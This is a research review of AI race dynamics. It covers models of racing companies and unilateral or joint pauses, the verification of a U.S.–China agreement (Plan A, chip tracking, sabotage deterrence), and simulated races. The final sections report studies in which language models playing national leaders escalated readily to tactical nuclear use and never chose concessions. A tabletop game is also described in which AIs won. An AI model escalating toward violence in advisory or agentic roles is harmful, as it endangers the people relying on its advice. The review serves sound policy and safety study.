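| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company adopts 0.06% alone | 35% at its rivals | About 20 months at its rivals | 57% |

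The common rule nearly halts capability research. The companies still finish because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share spent on capability research eventually amounts to a lot. Meanwhile, safety research continues, and its findings protect every later model.

When only one company restrains itself, as in the last row, its two rivals still want to beat each other, and risk falls only 27% as much as it would under a common rule.

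Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also has a modest effect. In all the cases above, companies use 5% of their computing power for safety. If a regulator requires 25% from every company, the risk in a race falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Without that rule, racing companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, would slow the race.

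The model probably exaggerates that response. The companies' payoff excludes revenue from customers, so they lose nothing by abandoning customers, whereas a real company would run short of money. A fall of 21 percentage points would also be a large effect for a rule about budgets. Even so, the comparison suggests that competition is harmful mainly because it reduces the time available, and that a developer can spend generously on safety and remain in a dangerous race.

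### How the results depend on the inputs

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the 18 months and the 75% only "for the sake of example" and warns that the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment are both highly uncertain. Gan also takes the three companies from this example, and uses its fall in risk to about 40% under strict regulation to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

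Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then adjusts the value of a head start until the model reproduces that figure. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would change if companies raced this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

Some results depend more on the inputs than others. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. The contest for the prize then accounts for an average of 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and leaves a 4% risk. But if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes companies settle on the assumed research share. No value does so if the risk at full speed is below about 12% either, because discounting and the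 shared hazard are enough to push companies past that share.

The most important assumption is that safety research reduces danger. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the world's exposure to dangerous AI models, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

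### How long a leading country could pause alone

An American rule that stretched takeoff to 69 months would allow China to overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because part of a follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, published work, models or model outputs, a process called diffusion, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy.

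Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula for catch-up time, the number of months a leader could stand still before the follower drew level. Let G be the gap in capability, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then moves at speed a + dG. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀:

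1. The gap shrinks by a + dG per month, quickly at first and more slowly as there is less left to copy.
2. After t months it is (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d.
3. It reaches zero at the time T for which e^(dT) = 1 + dG₀/a.

Write u for dG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Then

T = ln(1 + u)/d.

The lead is shorter than T. A follower keeping pace advances at speed a + dG₀, so it is G₀/(a + dG₀) months behind. T divided by this lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is always more than 1.

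If the lead is six months and the follower takes twelve months to catch up, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9 and d about 13% a month. These values give a catch-up time of ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. The follower gets roughly 80% of its progress from the leader. It moves at the leader's old speed when the halt begins and slows to a fifth of that speed by the time it draws level.

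This calculation does not confirm that the United States could pause for a year. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year and works back to the amount of diffusion it implies. Other combinations give these catch-up times:

| Lead | No diffusion | Half of progress from diffusion | 80% from diffusion | 90% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months | 10.2 months |
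| 6 months | 6.0 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months | 15.4 months |
| 8 months | 8.0 months | 11.1 months | 16.1 months | 20.5 months |

The formula treats the follower's own research as constant. Gan's fuller simulation lets research accelerate. In that simulation, a follower six months behind, with the same computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months even if it learned nothing from the leader.

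American efforts to stop distillation and theft could therefore lengthen or shorten a possible pause. In the simulation, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15 if the follower's own research stays the same. If the follower replaces the lost diffusion with its own research and keeps pace, the catch-up time falls. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds about a month and a half.

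### Slowing without stopping

A leader could also slow down without halting. If it moves at a steady speed v, and the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap G changes by v − a − dG each month and approaches (v − a)/d. The follower eventually overtakes the leader if and only if v is less than a and the leader does not finish first.

In Gan's simulation this threshold is very low. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match the follower with 0.13² of its usual research share of 50%, or about 0.86% of its computing power. But a leader that slows this much would lose almost all of its lead and have no time to react to a surprise. If it devoted only 0.06% to research, the share that suits the companies under a common rule, the follower would overtake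 it after about 14 months.

Gan considers whether a government could keep the hazard near 1% a month while delaying development by no more than 12 months, which leaves 30 months in all. Safety research would have to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. At the assumed productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months if all computing power went to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. The government therefore could not meet both goals if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, and even at 57%, no computing power would be left to build the model.

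### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

Gan next simulates American rules while China races at full speed. Two of them are proposals from the AI Futures Project. A risk ceiling makes companies slow down whenever the monthly hazard reaches a cap, and a model lag lets them use only older models for AI research. If nobody else is developing AI, the ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With China racing, both raise the risk to the world:

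| American policy | World risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | World risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with all computing power for customers | 71% | 96% |

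The ceiling and the lag both slow the leader late in takeoff, when models are most capable. This gives the follower time to catch up with highly capable models of its own, and Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. Under the ceiling, the part of the world's risk that comes from the follower rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole takeoff, while the pause puts it at the start.

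This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing late, when capable models can help with safety research and each month of slowdown is worth more. That reasoning is sound for a country with no close rival. The AI Futures Project itself notes that staying longer at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. It also expects that China might follow an American slowdown, or that Washington could speed up again if China came close. Gan's follower never responds, so the simulation tests the worst case.

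Pausing alone has a more serious problem, shown in the table's last column. It lowers the risk from 80% to 29% only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. If that country can't, the follower completes its own takeoff and the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. A longer takeoff also weakens the case for pausing alone. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the best unilateral pause leaves a 49% risk, even when the first to finish ends the danger.

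The follower's knowledge of safety then matters more than the length of the leader's pause. If both countries finish but the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, the risk after the same pause falls from 94% to 47%. A United States that paused alone would therefore have a strong interest in giving its safety research to China.

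## Models of a U.S.–China agreement and the means of checking it

If both countries paused, neither would fall behind, so the pause could last longer than the year or so the leading country might manage alone. In Gan's simulation, a joint pause with continued safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27% if it lasts 12 months, to 7% if it lasts 24 and to 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures again depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

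Each country would gain even more if it kept working in secret while the other kept its promise. An agreement has to remove that incentive on terms both governments will accept.

### The price of deterring a secret advance

Gan studies this problem as a game between two governments. Each values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, and they share control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. These numbers give four payoffs:

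| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances, with no answer from the rival | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and end up with 1.0.

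Suppose they now pay for inspectors, who discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. What matters is whether they discover it within the response window, the time in which the other country can still answer before the advance becomes decisive. For a window of w months, the chance is 1 − e^(−mw). A timely finding lets the other country restart its own programme, and both get 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. Cooperation then has to pass two tests:

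- Deterrence: if q is the chance of a timely finding, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. With a 12-month window, that takes about 0.032 findings a month.
- Participation: pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

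Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. At the start of the pause, this monitoring costs 0.032, well below the gain of 0.056.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a government that can count on 2.5 has a lot to lose. If it cheated anyway, inspectors working at this rate would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance, and 68% of such attempts would succeed. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would buy, slightly more than half would succeed. The agreement therefore protects much less against a government that misjudges the odds than against one that weighs them as Gan assumes.

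Monitoring also doesn't make cooperation the only stable outcome. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too but 0.6 by complying, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both have signed and paid.

### Why time runs out

During the pause, factories keep making chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, which doubles its research speed every year. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has the same amount of time to respond if it can restart at once.

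With less time to make a finding, inspectors must work at a higher rate. By month 24, deterrence takes 0.067 findings a month, more than either country will pay for. The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months long, at month 18.9 of the pause. Other assumptions move that date:

| Change to the baseline | Catch-up time needed | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
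| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 months | Never |

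Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer. In Gan's example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and lets each country accept more monitoring.

The 31.8-month limit results partly from cheaper monitoring and partly from the schedule of Gan's pause, which is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts.

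These dates are not forecasts. Gan has no evidence for the values of 1 and 4, and the limit depends on them. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas move the limit from month 18.9 to about month 11. Gan also assumes that a follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks, the limit can fall to month 12.4.

The definition of a successful breakout is also debatable. In the simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader then restarts and completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it militarily.

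A high risk of catastrophe can make an agreement harder to start. The leader's threat to restart the race deters cheating only if the leader prefers racing to waiting, as it does with Gan's payoffs (1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting). If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers that risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

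### Plan A

Gan's test is aimed at *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project. *Plan A* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, and is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance under supervision, pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

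Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the deal could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. A shared ceiling on capability then rises at the same rate in both countries. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train the models, but they publish their research.

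A five-year pause is longer than any limit in Gan's table. Plan A partly addresses this problem, because a cheater would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to find, whereas Gan's cheater uses its normal national programme. The AI Futures Project estimates these hidden chips at 1.5% of the total. Since Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, 1.5% of the chips would give about 12% of the speed. If the hidden stock never grew, the cheater would need almost 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first year. If the stock grew as fast as everyone else's computing power, the cheater would need only a little over three years. A long pause therefore depends heavily on controlling new chips.

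Publishing research, as the plan proposes, lets more companies and countries reach the frontier. This helps prevent a monopoly but also makes the rivals more evenly matched. In Gan's model, near equals have less time to respond to a secret advance.

A deal that broke down could also leave the world worse off than no deal at all. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the computing power built up in the meantime would make the next race much faster. This matters little to someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain anyway, but a lot to someone who puts the risk at 10%.

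Plan A's remedy is to make the growth in computing power reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how each country could disable the data centres its rival has built since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build in third countries (the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, say), where destroying a data centre would be less likely to start a war. If this worked, a breakdown of the deal would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had at the start, which would also stop Gan's clock.

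*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make computing power visible and open to destruction but has no real decision-making procedures. The omission is serious because the two governments would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling.

According to Astral Codex Ten, China might sign an agreement, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Gan's agreement, by contrast, preserves the existing balance, which makes a weaker country harder to satisfy. If the leader can expect 55% of control instead of half, the time limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. China's interest may therefore depend on whether the deal lets it catch up, which is also the term most likely to put off Washington.

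According to 80,000 Hours, the people who proposed the plan give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too.

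### What inspectors can find

Most verification proposals start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main technical reasons: frontier training needs a huge amount of computing power, and work on that scale is detectable.

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip to its data centre, however small the shipment.

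Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power), but may miss smaller ones.

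Inspectors with access to sales records would count chips more accurately than Epoch AI, and Plan A depends on their finding 98.5% of all chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips worldwide, including about 17,000 of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. *Additional research for Plan A* says that substantial uncertainty remains about covert projects.

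Inspectors at a declared data centre can check what the chips are doing by combining their own observations with camera footage and measurements of power use and network traffic. Because these checks cover every chip in the building, they work as well for small forbidden projects as for large ones. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient for monitored sites, but they don't analyse legal or political obstacles.

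The less disruptive tools aren't ready yet. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. That would make a pause much more expensive. In Gan's game, if the cost of pausing rose from 0.2 to more than about 0.44, the countries would be unwilling to pay for enough monitoring even on the first day. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology Plan A needs would take one to two years to prepare, and 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

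Auditors can use training records to check what a developer declares about a training run. The developer keeps a log of the run, and auditors repeat parts of the computation to see whether the results match. This can expose a false declaration about chips that inspectors already monitor, but it can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

Monitoring may also reveal too much. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a treaty under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size, and argues that each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Fear of espionage also hampered nuclear test-ban talks in 1963. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so governments that also worry about exposing secrets may accept less than 0.056 findings a month.

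All of these methods suit large, fixed installations. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

### When algorithms improve

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If a treaty banned only training runs above a fixed size, developers could eventually train dangerous models below that size, and the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

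Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could train an equally capable one on 10,000 chips after roughly two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster rate. A data centre with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. By the end of a five-year pause, even the slower rate would reduce the requirement to about 400 chips.

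Those rates assume that research continues, so a long pause would have to restrict research as well as training. Algorithmic progress greatly weakens limits on the size of a single training run, but it has less effect on limits on the total number of chips a developer may use for research, because researchers need chips to test many of their ideas.

Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

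Inspectors could also monitor AI researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and lists 28 measures, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Such auditors have a precedent in the resident inspectors that the U.S. nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher guesses that a credible legal ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its former level.

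Automating AI research could make checks on research staff much less effective. AI models that conduct research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections. Checks on staff will be most useful if an agreement begins while people still do much of the research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that such projects would be relatively easy to sabotage.

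In Gan's game, a harsher punishment lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, from 32% to 22% if a caught cheater's payoff is 0 instead of 1.0. But Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is correct. When the punishment is sabotage, a false alarm means attacking a country that has done nothing wrong.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that an arrangement based on threats of sabotage would last. It is stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold now, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but smaller projects would be harder to see. Security would also have to keep dangerous models from terrorists while still letting rival governments get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under the policy they favour,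 an internationally agreed halt. However, they credit the threats with slowing AI while requiring little cooperation.

Plan A uses a similar threat, but the two governments agree in advance on what each may destroy. That should make misunderstanding less likely, though it requires the trust and negotiation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Sharing safety research

Rivals can also cooperate on safety while competing on capability, but some safety research is risky to share because it makes models more useful. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers improves both its safety and its performance.

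Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess joint work for four dangers. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They compare four areas:

- Verification research mostly develops ways to confirm claims that a country has already made, so it adds little to capability. It can expose details of hardware and security, and a partner might tamper with a shared tool. Developing it in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second danger.
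- Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what both sides already know.
- Shared infrastructure, such as computing power and research software, could serve capability research just as well as safety research.
- Joint evaluations can touch on national secrets, especially when they test a model's knowledge of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation would be easier on verification and protocols than in other areas, though they don't rule those out. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

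Sharing safety knowledge, however, does little to make up for a lack of time to develop it. In Gan's simulation, the risk halves when China adopts half of the safety progress the United States makes during a year-long pause. In a full-speed race that both countries complete, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the leader has had little time to make progress it could share.

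Verification research could also make a pause feasible by lowering the cost of monitoring. In Gan's game, no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. At half that cost, an agreement becomes possible because the window needed is shorter than the 4.4 months such a follower takes to catch up.

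## Experiments and simulated races

Most of the models above assume that players work out their best move. Companies and governments may not, so researchers have also run small races with paid volunteers, officials and AI models as competitors.

### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people recruited online and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a Safe move, worth 1 step, and an Unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

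The player who had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Each round also paid up to 2.4 points, always more for an Unsafe move than for a Safe one. Only a winner or a tied player risked losing these earnings. Such a player lost all of them with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, after making only Unsafe moves, and faced half that risk after making Unsafe moves half the time.

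Under these rules, even a careful player has a reason to move Unsafe. In a nine-round race with the maximum risk set at 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single Unsafe move, that player wins by half a step, runs a 10% risk and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets 8.6. If the other player answers with one Unsafe move, the two are level again and each can expect 54 points, which is far better than 8.6 for the player who answers but worse for both than the 59 they would get by staying Safe.

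Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often that person played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Share of Unsafe moves after round 1 | Participants from South Africa |
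|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The 10% group did play Unsafe more often. But the researchers added this group after seeing their first results, and recruited it from a different mix of countries. Once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Across all three groups, the 338 participants chose Safe about 42% of the time, even though Unsafe paid more in every round. This is weak evidence against the claim that competition makes safety collapse.

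### What the researchers found afterwards

When the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was a response to the rival's last move. In their fullest analysis, for a player who was roughly level in the race and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.84 (a coefficient of 0.607). If that player would otherwise have been equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe, the chance of playing Unsafe would rise from 50% to about 65%.

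Part of that effect may arise because two habitually aggressive players will both make many Unsafe moves even if neither responds to the other. The type of analysis the researchers had registered allows for this by giving each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. It yields a coefficient of 0.282, so the odds rise by only a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

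The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker, and the title overstates it. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that combines these situations finds slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead.

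Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than tests of predictions registered in advance. Someone who examines twenty unrelated patterns should expect one to pass a 5% test by luck, and readers can't easily tell how many patterns a researcher considered. The response to a rival's move is the more credible of the two findings, because it is larger and appears in every version of the main analysis. But it is still a correlation, because the experimenters did not control the rivals' moves. A proper test would register the prediction in a new experiment and vary the rival's moves deliberately.

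The risk in this race was also private, in that a rival's Unsafe moves could keep a player from winning the prize but could not destroy what the player had already earned. An AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. Sharing the risk might make people more careful, because if their restraint slowed the rival down, it would protect them from the rival's disaster as well as their own. It might also make them less careful if they expected the rival to cause a disaster anyway, as in Tan's model. An experiment with private risk can't show which of these would happen.

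### Officials and experts at the table

Volunteers playing for a few pounds know little about how governments work. Tabletop exercises, in which participants act out decisions in an invented scenario, can include people who understand this well.

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game about the race to advanced AI. Players usually form four teams representing technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises what the game's developers reported in 2024. The companies generally end up racing each other. They stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. A government that thinks it is falling behind sometimes uses military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system, and the developers have become more worried about this over time. They also found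 that chip supply disruptions slow AI development in the game without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

These observations are useful for imagining how a race might go wrong, but they are weak evidence about how often it would. They come from the people who designed and ran the game, who may have noticed patterns because they expected them. Rules that offer large rewards for advanced AI may produce a race no matter who plays. Players may also take risks because a cautious game is dull. A player who represents Beijing is acting out an idea of what Beijing would do, which may be the same idea that makes people think a race is inevitable.

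In one game of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, a competent American leadership that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the competent and worried government, which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage in that game, which fits Kokotajlo's view that an American slowdown would do more to slow China than the reverse. But this compares only two games, and the exercise draws the AI's goals partly at random, so luck alone could explain the difference.

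RAND, an American research organisation, has run a larger series called Infinite Potential. According to Girven, a member of the team, it held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios. The two-hour sessions add up to more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. Many scenarios have little to do with racing. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants play the principal members of the U.S. National Security Council.

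*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to the present question. In six sessions, participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. They had to advise the president on how to respond.

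Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. Beyond that, their advice depended on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, quick enough to bypass the government's usual procedures.

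Predd and colleagues also report that participants struggled to judge technical claims, such as whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had reached it. They wanted the government to be able to answer such questions quickly, and to know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

The exercise is a limited test of whether countries must race, because participants are told at the start that China is racing, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. All the participants also advise the American president, so none of them has to decide how Beijing would react to an offer. The exercise does provide evidence that experienced people who receive the same alarming intelligence can disagree about whether to race.

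### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run hundreds of games with AI models in the time it takes to organise one session with officials. The results are also useful in practice because American national security agencies have begun to use such models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games across seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war.

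The models escalated readily. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes imitated accidents by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model chose one, even when it was losing.

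Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of its eight games against those models. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular crisis scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed.

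This matters in practice to anyone who would consult a model about an AI race. A government that had just learned of a rival's plan to reach AGI within 12 months would be asking for help under a deadline, and a model that had seemed cautious in ordinary tests might give it quite different advice.

Threats also worked badly. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear actions. A game between two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. If states tried to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, AI advisers that treated every threat as a reason to escalate would be dangerous.

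Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. Each player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a game lasts up to ten rounds. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini) played 80 games of each version, always against copies of themselves:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack | Games with an attack in round 1 |
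|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown to them | 65% | 51 of 80 |
| Three players | 81% | 59 of 80 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% | 33 of 80 |

In the third version, the models often justified attacking by backward induction. In the last round, a player has no future cooperation to lose, so it should attack. Since both players know this, they have no cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

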